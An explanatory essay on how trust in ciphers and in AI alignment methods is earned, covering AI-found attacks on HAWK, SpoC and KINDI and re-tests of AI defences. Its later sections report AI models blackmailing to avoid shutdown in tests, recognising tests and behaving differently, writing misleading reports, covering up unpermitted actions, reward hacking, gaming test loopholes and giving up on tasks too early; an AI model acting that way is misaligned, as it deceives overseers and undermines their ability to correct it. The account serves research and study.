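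There is still reason to move quickly to ML-KEM, even though it has just lost some of its support, because most users would otherwise stay with RSA or elliptic curves, which are much more exposed to quantum attack. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that a quantum computer could break a 2,048-bit RSA key with about three billion of its most demanding operations, or roughly 2^31. Quantum computers would therefore be able to break RSA long before they could run the new lattice attack. In Mosca's terms, the attack may have shortened z for ML-KEM a little, but z for RSA is still much shorter, and each year of delay adds another year of messages that depend on RSA.

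Someone who distrusts lattices more than CIRG does can reach the same conclusion, because adding ML-KEM to an elliptic curve in a hybrid can't make the encryption easier to break unless the new software has a bug.

As a precaution, CIRG did recommend using the highest security level each application can support, which for ML-KEM means a public key of 1,568 bytes instead of 800. It also encouraged hybrids and systems that can replace a scheme quickly, and urged NIST to standardise more schemes of different kinds, even if they are slower.

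Ryan's advice was calmer in tone than NIST's. He told people who already use the affected standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose secrets through a mistake in a rushed change than through the new attack. He expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the attack means. His advice doesn't really conflict with NIST's, because NIST was urging people who still rely on the old schemes to act quickly.

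NIST had other reasons for confidence. Dustin Moody, who leads its post-quantum work, said that every round of evaluation so far had removed at least one scheme because of a newly found flaw (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). The surviving schemes have been through those rounds. NIST did change its mind about how soon to retire the old schemes. On October 27 it published a timetable for retiring them, and five weeks later it was planning a faster one.

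### A retirement without a published attack

That change had little to do with lattices. The discoveries US agencies announced on December 2 concern cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies describe them as weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and say they are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company has said which schemes are affected or how badly, but both have moved their own migration deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027.

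On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves, from March 15, 2027. Visitors to a website that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google gave 102 days' notice, compared with the more than three years Microsoft had given for SHA-1.

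Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256, and two experts interpreted the NSA's instructions differently. Matishak and Martin reported that the NSA had told operators of secret government systems to look for certain unapproved schemes, some of them widely used on the web. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the list included P-256 and another 256-bit curve, Curve25519, while the guidance still allowed a larger curve and RSA for some purposes. He concluded that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) pointed out that the NSA's earlier guidance had already required the larger curve and long RSA keys, so its list would look the same with or without a new attack. Hurst added that people can know what to do without settling the question.

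If Valsorda is right, one half of some hybrids is weaker than the other. Google recommends a hybrid that pairs ML-KEM with Curve25519, and people who use that hybrid may already be relying mainly on ML-KEM, the lattice-based half.

People have retired a primitive on the NSA's word before. NIST published the original SHA in 1993, and the NSA soon had it replaced with SHA-1, which added a single rotation of bits. The NSA didn't explain what was wrong with the original. Outsiders learned the reason only in 1998, when Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that found collisions in the original in about 2^61 operations but did not work on SHA-1. Schneier cited this in 2005 as a precedent for leaving SHA-1 early. Leaving the original SHA was easier, though, because hardly anyone had started using it.

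## Is it the years or the effort that earns trust?

Cryptographers often sum up a scheme's record by giving its age. For example, AES has been a standard since 2001, and McEliece's scheme dates from 1978. But people, and now AI models, break ciphers by working on them, and a scheme's age is only a rough guide to how hard anyone has tried. It becomes a poor guide when the amount of effort changes suddenly.

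### What survival shows

Suppose you know only that a scheme has gone t years without a break. How likely is it to last another s years?

If breaks come at a constant average rate of λ per year, a scheme's chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so we start by treating every value as equally likely. After t years without a break, high values look implausible, because a scheme with a high rate would probably have failed by now. By Bayes' rule, the weight on each value is now proportional to e^(−λt), and scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives t·e^(−λt).

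To find the chance of s more quiet years, average e^(−λs) over those weights:

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t · ∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ = t / (t + s),

where λ runs from zero to infinity. A scheme that has lasted ten years has a 10/11 chance, or 91%, of lasting one more, and an even chance of lasting another ten.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same argument about software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Regulators wanted the most critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, and testers have no other evidence, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to run the program for a billion hours without failure, which is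 about 114,000 years.

The formula underestimates how long ciphers survive. Of NIST's 69 post-quantum candidates, 48 were unbroken after the first round, which took 13 months. The formula gives each of them about a 19% chance of lasting until November 2023, nearly five years later, but 75% of them did.

Much of the trouble comes from the starting assumption that all rates are equally likely. It makes a rate between 100 and 101 breaks a year as likely as one between 0 and 1, which nobody believes about a design by experts. It also gives no real weight to the chance that a scheme has no flaw anyone will ever find. Suppose that chance is 50%, and that otherwise the rate follows an exponential distribution with an average of one break in ten years. After ten quiet years, the chance that the scheme has no such flaw rises to two thirds, and the chance of another ten quiet years is 8/9 instead of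 1/2.

So the formula describes someone whose only evidence is age. Cryptographers usually have other evidence too, but they should be able to say what it is.

### Counting effort

The same derivation works if λ is the rate of breaks per unit of effort. Let E be all the effort that people have spent attacking the scheme, and F the effort they are about to spend. The chance that it survives is

E / (E + F).

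Suppose attackers have done one unit of work a year for ten years. If they do one more unit next year, past work will be 10/11 of the total, the same fraction we get by counting years. If they do ten units next year, it will be 10/20. The scheme is equally old in both cases.

If effort doubles every year, the scheme never becomes safer by this measure. Each year adds roughly as much work as all the earlier years combined (after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of work, the next year adds 16), so the chance of surviving the next year stays close to one half, whether the scheme is five years old or fifty.

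This version relies on its own shaky assumptions, including that every hour of work is equally likely to find the attack. In practice, attackers find the easy flaws early, and many later hours repeat earlier work, particularly if the attackers all think alike. A thousand copies of one AI model may be much less than a thousand times as useful as one copy. But a partial result can make the next hour far more productive than the last.

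Judging trust by effort also assumes that effort has a common unit, but nobody knows how many words of model output equal a year of a good cryptographer's time. Some attacks depend on ideas from other fields. SIKE was broken using a theorem older than the scheme, and more hours from people who didn't know the theorem might have achieved nothing.

### When quiet years mislead

In 2010 Sandy Clark, Stefan Frei, Matt Blaze and Jonathan Smith published *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, a study of security flaws in new software. They collected up to a decade of data on popular operating systems, servers and applications, and measured how long people took to report the first few flaws in each new version. The wait for the first flaw was often longer than the gap between the first and the second, even though there were more flaws to find at the start. They called this initial delay the honeymoon effect,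 and concluded that its length depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the software, rather than on its quality.

Attackers broke NIST's post-quantum candidates as a group fastest in the first round, probably because a contest gathers people who are ready to start at once. A scheme that appears outside a contest, or uses mathematics that few people know, may well have an early period with few successful attacks.

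Years without a published attack can also mean that attackers are keeping their results secret. Polish cryptanalysts worked out the wiring of Germany's Enigma cipher machine in 1932, but the German armed forces relied on it until 1945, and Britain kept its own wartime success against it secret until the 1970s. Enigma's users could have counted each year without a known break as further evidence that it was safe.

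Sometimes a cipher stays unbroken because hardly anyone has tried to break it. SpoC was a candidate in NIST's contest for ciphers suited to small devices, which began in 2019. Public attacks had worked only on weakened versions, or on a smaller variant with a lot of data. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) report in *CryptanalysisBench* that two AI models independently recovered the key of the full 128-bit scheme with two queries. SpoC normally scrambles its starting state, which contains the key, but it skips that step when there is nothing to encrypt. The attacker requests the encryption of an empty message and of a one-block message, works out the internal state from the replies, and runs the scrambling backwards to get the key.

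One of the models also broke KINDI, an encryption scheme from NIST's post-quantum project. KINDI's designers had left out a standard safety check to save time, because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof was wrong, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had noticed the error before.

Offering a prize does not guarantee that a problem gets attention. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi offered money to anyone who could break small versions of McEliece's scheme. It labelled each challenge with the bits of work a naive search would take, and by the deadline nobody had solved one labelled above 83 bits. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes solving five harder ones with a method that came out of experiments with AI, including a 252-bit challenge that took six minutes on a laptop. However, the method suits only particular parameters,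 and most of this year's new attacks of this general kind would still need more than 2^256 operations against the real Classic McEliece.

### HAWK

HAWK, a signature scheme that dropped out of the third round of NIST's contest, is the best documented case of AI effort overtaking years of review. Its designers published the idea in 2022 and entered it in the contest on June 1, 2023. By May 14, 2026, it had passed two rounds and was the only lattice scheme left. Its signatures take 555 bytes, and cheap devices can produce them quickly.

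Towards the end of the second round, Liu (2025) wrote in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* that NIST "would still like to encourage attempts to cryptanalyze these schemes". When NIST moved HAWK to the third round, it called the scheme's security assumptions "relatively novel".

The secret in HAWK is an ordinary square grid, described in a confusing way. Take the points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. You can reach all of them by adding and subtracting copies of two slanted arrows, (2, 1) and (5, 3). Now hide the arrows and publish only their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and their dot product, 13, which fixes the angle between them. The puzzle is to find the combinations of arrows that point along the grid's axes. One of them is three copies of the first arrow minus one of the second. You can check from the published numbers alone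 that its squared length is

9·5 − 2·3·13 + 34 = 1.

Trial and error is enough to find a set of axes in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions. The owner of the key uses a known set of axes to sign, and anyone else who finds such a set can forge signatures.

A symmetry of a square grid is a movement that carries the grid onto itself. Swapping the two axes, for example, leaves the points on the diagonal in place, and those points form a one-dimensional lattice. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a nontrivial symmetry of HAWK's hidden grid could shift the search to a lattice with at most half the dimensions. That would halve the number of security bits. But the attacker sees only a slanted description of the grid, and van Gent and Pulles had no way to find such a symmetry from it. They wrote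 that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

Claude Mythos Preview found a way to obtain the kind of symmetry van Gent and Pulles needed. HAWK's keys consist of polynomials in a symbol ζ, and anyone can replace ζ with −ζ, which flips the sign of every odd power. Doing this to the secret key gives a second, slightly different key, and the matrix that turns one into the other leads to such a symmetry.

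Computing that matrix directly would require the secret key. However, Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and the matrix is one of its shortest vectors. A method published in 2023 by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, can find those vectors. Van Gent and Pulles' method then turns the symmetry into a working key. For HAWK-512, the hardest step is now a shortest vector problem in 257 dimensions, rather than the 452 the designers had expected.

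| Version | Purpose | Work before | Work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | Lower security level | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | Higher security level | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The first row, from Anthropic's announcement, uses a coarser unit than the other two. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) puts the main stage of the attack on HAWK-256 at 2^52 of the elementary steps used in those two rows. The attack on that version takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, as The Hacker News reported, and produces a key whose signatures NIST's test software accepts. Attacking the two versions meant for use is still far from feasible, so this is a partial break.

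Anthropic says that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They explain on the Hawk website that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its team, without further comment. Ducas took it calmly, saying in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*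 (2026) that the team had deliberately pushed for efficiency and "went one step too far".

It took 60 hours of AI work to find an attack that three years of human review had missed, but the attack used methods that people had published in 2023 and 2025. Van Gent thinks that only one modest step was missing. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. In 2024, other researchers had already found a symmetry that broke one of HAWK's original assumptions, and the designers then rewrote that assumption.

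Other people were also making progress on attacking HAWK. In a preprint dated July 17, Hengyi Luo described a weaker attack that he said GPT-5.6 had produced with little guidance. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted on July 30, describes another attack, which for HAWK-512 requires finding shortest vectors in 385 dimensions. Even without Anthropic's work, HAWK's security would probably have been in doubt by August.

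The years mattered for HAWK because they gave people time to invent the pieces, which a model working for 60 hours in 2022 would have had to invent itself. But once the pieces existed, 14 months passed before anyone published the missing step, and then several attacks appeared within two weeks. The extra effort cost a hundred thousand dollars, perhaps a year's pay for one researcher, which is not enormous for a field that wanted to protect the internet with such a scheme. HAWK's age had made the earlier effort look larger than it was.

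### More hours or better attackers?

Fluri and colleagues offer a more systematic view with a benchmark of 191 tasks, most of them schemes from four NIST contests. A model gets a scheme's source code and two hours to write a program that breaks it. A separate environment holds the secret key and answers only the requests that a real attacker could make, such as encrypting a chosen message. The program then has to work against fresh keys. If it only has to tell two cases apart, it must be right at least 17 times out of 20, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

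People had already broken 49 of the schemes in practice. For nearly all of the other 142, Fluri and colleagues could find no practical attack in the literature, so they tested the models on weakened versions as well as the full scheme. They published these results in July 2026:

| Model and time | Broken, of 49 with known practical attacks | Broken in some version, of the other 142 | Broken at full strength, of the other 142 |
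|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 2 hours | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2 hours | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 2 hours | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, 2 hours | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2 hours | 42 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 47 | 75 | 21 |

The last column overstates how weak the schemes are, because most of the breaks came from mistakes in the designers' sample code. In two hours, the five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength. Ten fell because of code mistakes, two had gaps in their specifications, and only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in their design. Most of the additional schemes that Mythos 5 broke in 16 hours also had faulty code.

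The benchmark also allows a rough test of the effort formula. After two hours, Mythos 5 had left 81 of the 142 schemes unbroken in every version. Under the formula, only 2/16 of those, about ten, should have survived another 14 hours, but about 67 did. On most of the tasks where the extra time helped, the model had already spotted the weakness in the short run and needed longer to write or run the attack. For example, it broke SIKE after 8.9 hours, using the attack published in 2022.

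Changing the attacker made more difference than adding time. With the same two hours, Mythos 5 broke 24 more schemes than Opus 4.8, whereas giving Mythos 5 eight times as long added 14. Among older Claude models, Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 easier schemes and Sonnet 4.5 only nine. So a scheme that has resisted one model for a long time may still fall quickly to the next, much as DES resisted everybody until differential cryptanalysis.

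The models were weaker at inventing methods. In May 2026, Alex Biryukov and two colleagues published an attack on the function at the core of AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The attack applies when someone reuses one secret with several different public values, and its main method needs as few as 11 of those values. No model rediscovered that method. Two models found a trick that was not in the paper, but it needed about 24 values. The paper appeared after the models' training data ended, so this result is cleaner evidence than the results on the other 48 schemes with known practical attacks, because the models may have remembered those attacks. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that a scheme "was broken, known attacks exist" and then that it should work from first principles.

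### The cost of checking

Effort adds to what cryptographers know only after somebody has checked the result. The HAWK attack was easy to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers a key. The attack on seven rounds of AES was harder to check, because nobody will ever run it. Mythos Preview devised it in a week, producing about a billion tokens (fragments of words). According to Anthropic, two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers, and they spent several hundred hours learning the field, checking the argument and writing the paper. Experts might have been quicker, but there are few of them. If a model can produce one such result a week, a team that needs a month to check each one will fall behind.

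AI can help with checking too. On June 25, a month before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed a much more serious attack on HAWK, one requiring computation that would have grown only polynomially with the size of the key. It rested on four assumptions that they called very plausible but had not tested. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, built the attack with help from AI models in two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts in a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 attempts at size 16.

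The error was in the fourth assumption, which set each attempt's chance of success too high. On July 5, Saarinen (2026) submitted *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time*, which gives a computer-checked argument that, under some explicit assumptions, the attack takes more than polynomial time. Nelson and colleagues corrected their paper the same day. Cong Ling, a co-author of that paper, later said on NIST's forum that AI had outpaced his group both in attacking HAWK and in finding the mistake.

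That was resolved quickly and well, but it depended on having a small version to try. For attacks that nobody can run at any useful size, the alternative is a proof that a computer can verify. Saarinen predicts that conferences will start to require such proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. He notes that some papers already have 50 pages of proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

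### Reporting the attacks that failed

If effort matters more than age, cryptographers need to know how much effort has gone into attacking a scheme. Much of that work now happens inside AI companies, and outsiders hear mainly about the successes. They know that Anthropic spent about $100,000 on attacking HAWK. If the company had spent as much on each of the other eight third-round candidates and made no progress, that would be a reason to trust those schemes more. But if it never tried them, the lack of a reported attack is not evidence that they are secure.

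This is why CIRG, the panel that assessed the lattice attack in November, urged AI companies to tell cryptographers which attacks they had tried, which schemes had held out and how much work had gone into each. The effort formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose outsiders have put one unit of work into breaking a scheme, a company has secretly put in another, and both have failed. Outsiders who know only about their own work would give the scheme a 1/2 chance of surviving the next unit. If they also knew about the company's work, they would give it 2/3. They could also avoid repeating the company's failed attempts.

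CIRG has already counted Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on the main unstructured lattice schemes, together with the company's theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. The panel didn't say in its statement how hard Anthropic had looked, which makes the evidence harder to weigh.

Money and hours would not be enough, because a model can use up both without really trying. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, Mythos Preview kept concluding that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher. A report at that point would have listed AES as having resisted the model, when the model had barely attacked it. Mythos Preview began to find new ideas after a researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Later, during the work on seven rounds, the researcher still had to steer it away from easy results and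 from switching to another cipher. Fluri and colleagues saw something similar when models faced schemes at full strength. Most of the models decided the scheme was secure and used their remaining time to look for loopholes in the test.

A useful report would therefore describe the approaches a model tried and how far each one got, as a good paper on a reduced-round attack does. Companies may hesitate to publish that much detail, because a list of attacks that nearly worked would help anyone trying to complete them. They could give the report to the scheme's designers first, as Anthropic did with HAWK. The report would also need a date and the model's name, because Opus 4.8's failure to break a scheme doesn't show that Mythos 5 would fail too.

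## Do methods for aligning AI hold up as attacks on them improve?

Cryptographers learn something when a cipher survives another year because of how they test it. The cipher is public and doesn't change, and everyone agrees on what would count as breaking it. The attackers are independent of the designers and can easily make repeated attempts. People can use an older scheme until the testing is over, so nobody has to rely on the new one before then. Without these conditions, a year with no successful attack might only mean that nobody looked for one, or that people tested something else.

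### Running the same trial on an AI model

AES is the same function on every laptop, but an alignment method is more like a recipe, and people rely on the model it produces. The method can stay the same for years while developers apply it to a new model every few months. Developers can use tests of the previous model to judge the new one only if the method works the same way on both.

The effort formula shows roughly how much evidence can be lost when a new model replaces a tested one. If testers have put ten units of work into a model without finding a serious failure, the chance that the next unit also finds none is 10/11. If only a tenth of that evidence carries over to the model's successor, the chance for the successor is 1/2.

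Researchers also disagree about what would count as a break. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from how models do their work. It reports that models tend to play down problems and sometimes write reports that convince a reviewer of achievements that aren't real. Occasionally this works even on a reviewer told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

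Both descriptions could be true of the same model. A cipher's designers claim that breaking it takes a specific number of operations, such as 2^128, and a single valid attack that takes fewer refutes the claim. AI developers don't make such precise claims about how a model will behave. If they adopted cryptographers' strictest standard, under which an attacker who guesses correctly between two options 50.1% of the time can count as a break, every model in use would count as broken.

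Outside attackers usually need a company's permission to study its best models closely. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that questions remain about how independent the evaluators are and how good their science is.

It is easy to run many trials on a model, but passing them all doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If a model fails with probability p each time, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures if the same situation came up a million times.

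The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A cipher computes the same function whoever runs it, but a model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour as tests and scored 0% on them. A million more trials of the same kind would not have shown how the model behaves in use.

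The last condition, an older scheme to fall back on, is easier to meet. A company can keep using last year's model, which is less capable but has a longer record, while people test the new one.

Cryptography's hybrids are harder to copy in AI alignment, because the combined methods may miss the same failures. Developers combine several alignment methods and safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Two methods that each miss 10% of failures will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, predicts a lot of overlap among methods for monitoring and containing AI systems. Even people who are optimistic about these methods typically expect them to stop working eventually, when humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that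 will happen, and all the methods may fail at about the same time.

### Re-testing published defences

The longest record of attack and defence in AI concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier label a cat as a lorry. Researchers have proposed many defences, and three times a group has later checked a batch of them.

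In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference, ICLR, had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly, and published the results before the conference met. Two years later Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry re-tested 13 more from leading conferences and got past all of them. Their designers knew about the earlier failures, and most had tried to attack their own defences properly.

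The third re-test, in October 2025, covered language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce harmful content that it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

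| Re-test | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9, for image classifiers | 6 broken, 1 partly broken |
| 2020 | 13, for image classifiers | All 13 broken |
| October 2025 | 12, for language models | None held up, and attacks on most succeeded over 90% of the time |

Most of the 12 designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Against two of the defences, as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, but more than 95% did once the attackers adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 people. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the standard attacks succeeded in none.

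They did not need a new kind of attack for this. The designers had mostly tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose programs with little computing time. This is like testing a new cipher only against published attacks on other ciphers. Nasr and colleagues consider such testing worse than what researchers on adversarial examples did ten years earlier.

The results don't establish anything like a security level for these defences, because Nasr and colleagues allowed attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much each defence could withstand. They also picked the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so the failure rate may not be typical. But they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can beat it in a day on ordinary rented hardware.

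Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up. Both trained the classifier on images that had already been attacked, a technique developed by Mądry's group at MIT. The group had also released a trained classifier and invited anyone to attack it, within a strict limit on how much they could change each pixel. The challenge met nearly all the conditions of a good trial, and attacks on the classifier improved much as they do on a sound cipher. The classifier recognised about 47% of the attacked images at first, and better attacks lowered that to 44% within a few years. The defence was weak from the start, failing on more than half the images, but its designers had measured that weakness honestly.

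Carlini co-wrote all three re-tests. A few people produced much of this evidence, and the many defences they never examined are supported only by their designers' claims.

### Who is the attacker?

In all these cases, somebody outside the system was trying to beat the defence. An alignment method has to work even when nobody is attacking, so people disagree about whether security norms apply to it.

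In Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a security professional named Coral explains to a philanthropist why secure software is so hard to write. She divides the skill into two parts and calls the easier one "ordinary paranoia", which is imagining an adversary and blocking the attacks that come to mind. Many programmers can do this. If someone might steal the password file, they guard the file. A programmer with the deeper skill stores only a hash of each password, so that the system depends less on the file staying secret. Yudkowsky warns that people who have learned only the easier part tend to overestimate how safe they are.

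In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral turns to systems so new that their builders have to invent best practices. Coral considers their position much more serious than that of someone building a simple website, who can copy what others do and use software that experts have already checked.

Yudkowsky doesn't think this requires a human attacker. In an earlier talk, he compared alignment to cryptography because a powerful AI system searches through an enormous number of options and may find the rare one where its designers' reasoning fails, even though nobody is trying to make it fail.

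Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had made similar points. Pope thinks computer security is a poor analogy for machine learning, because someone training a model usually faces no intelligent opponent looking for weak points. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. He also argues that developers train the whole system directly, whereas evolution could shape human minds only through genes, so the ways in which humans have escaped evolution's "aims" are weak evidence about AI.

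A reader commenting on Pope's post disagreed, at least for children who are meant to become intelligent and independent. The reader cited a style of teaching that uses carefully planned examples so that pupils reliably infer the intended rule rather than another that fits the same examples.

Others have questioned Yudkowsky's claim with an example from security. PayPal's founders had not expected fraud to be a central problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at stopping it. That suggests ordinary engineers can learn security as they go. But PayPal learned from thieves who were already stealing from it, and it could afford the losses. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree largely about whether AI developers will also get to learn from their failures. If early failures are small and visible, developers can repair them as PayPal did, but Yudkowsky expects some failures to be too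 large to repair.

Pope's point about opponents is right for some failures but not others. Jailbreaks have human attackers. In training, no person is looking for flaws, but the process reinforces whatever scores well, so it can push the model towards loopholes in the scoring. This is called reward hacking.

Deployed models have also done harm without any attacker telling them to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up actions their rules did not allow, and cyberattacks on real people and systems. A developer therefore can't assume that no opponent exists, since the tests are partly meant to find that out, though such incidents don't show that a model has lasting hostile goals.

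### From one situation to another

When no one is attacking an alignment method, it mostly fails by not carrying over to situations its training didn't cover. Anthropic saw this with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix this.

They first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which an AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, but training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons worked much better. They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

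| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the models differ on an automated audit that covers many other kinds of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained to give advice did best. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas before release, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

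A developer who trains on cases like the test can therefore end up worse informed, because the score improves while the underlying problem largely remains and the test can no longer detect it. Schneier's untrained client did something similar when he patched his cipher against the one attack he had seen.

Kutasov and colleagues were encouraged by the advice data because it worked in situations unlike those it described. Lindsey, who works on interpreting models at the same company, was less positive that December. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best of many methods they had tried, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

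A method's success also depends on the model. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a different result from a related experiment. Documents about badly behaved AI systems made a model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. On realistic tests, whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour made little difference. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, and nobody knows which difference was responsible.

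The order of training can matter too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training each on documents about a different set of principles. The models ended up with different values. Someone who tested the later stage on only one model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The most encouraging evidence is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small models with two to seven billion parameters. The agents worked for up to 48 hours on each failure, at about $4 an hour per agent. For each failure, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

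However, the results did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, much as Anthropic had found with its dilemmas. The ten failures were also limited to ones that a benchmark can measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about research whose results are harder to check. It argues that even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, the agents could produce a badly misleading safety case (the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use).

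Sometimes a method weakens because the models change, without anyone inventing an attack on it. For example, developers look for signs of trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A cipher can't lose security in this way, because its design stays the same.

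### Debate: a method with a public design

People can study the design of some alignment methods without reference to any particular model. The best example is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. Debate is meant for questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a human picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

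Debate came with a theorem about a judge who can check only short, simple claims. Without a debate, this judge can confirm an answer only if someone supplies a solution that is quick to check, like a finished Sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle what is probably a far larger class of problems, including many in which a player must plan against every possible reply. The judge needs to follow only one line of the argument, because each debater attacks the other's weakest point.

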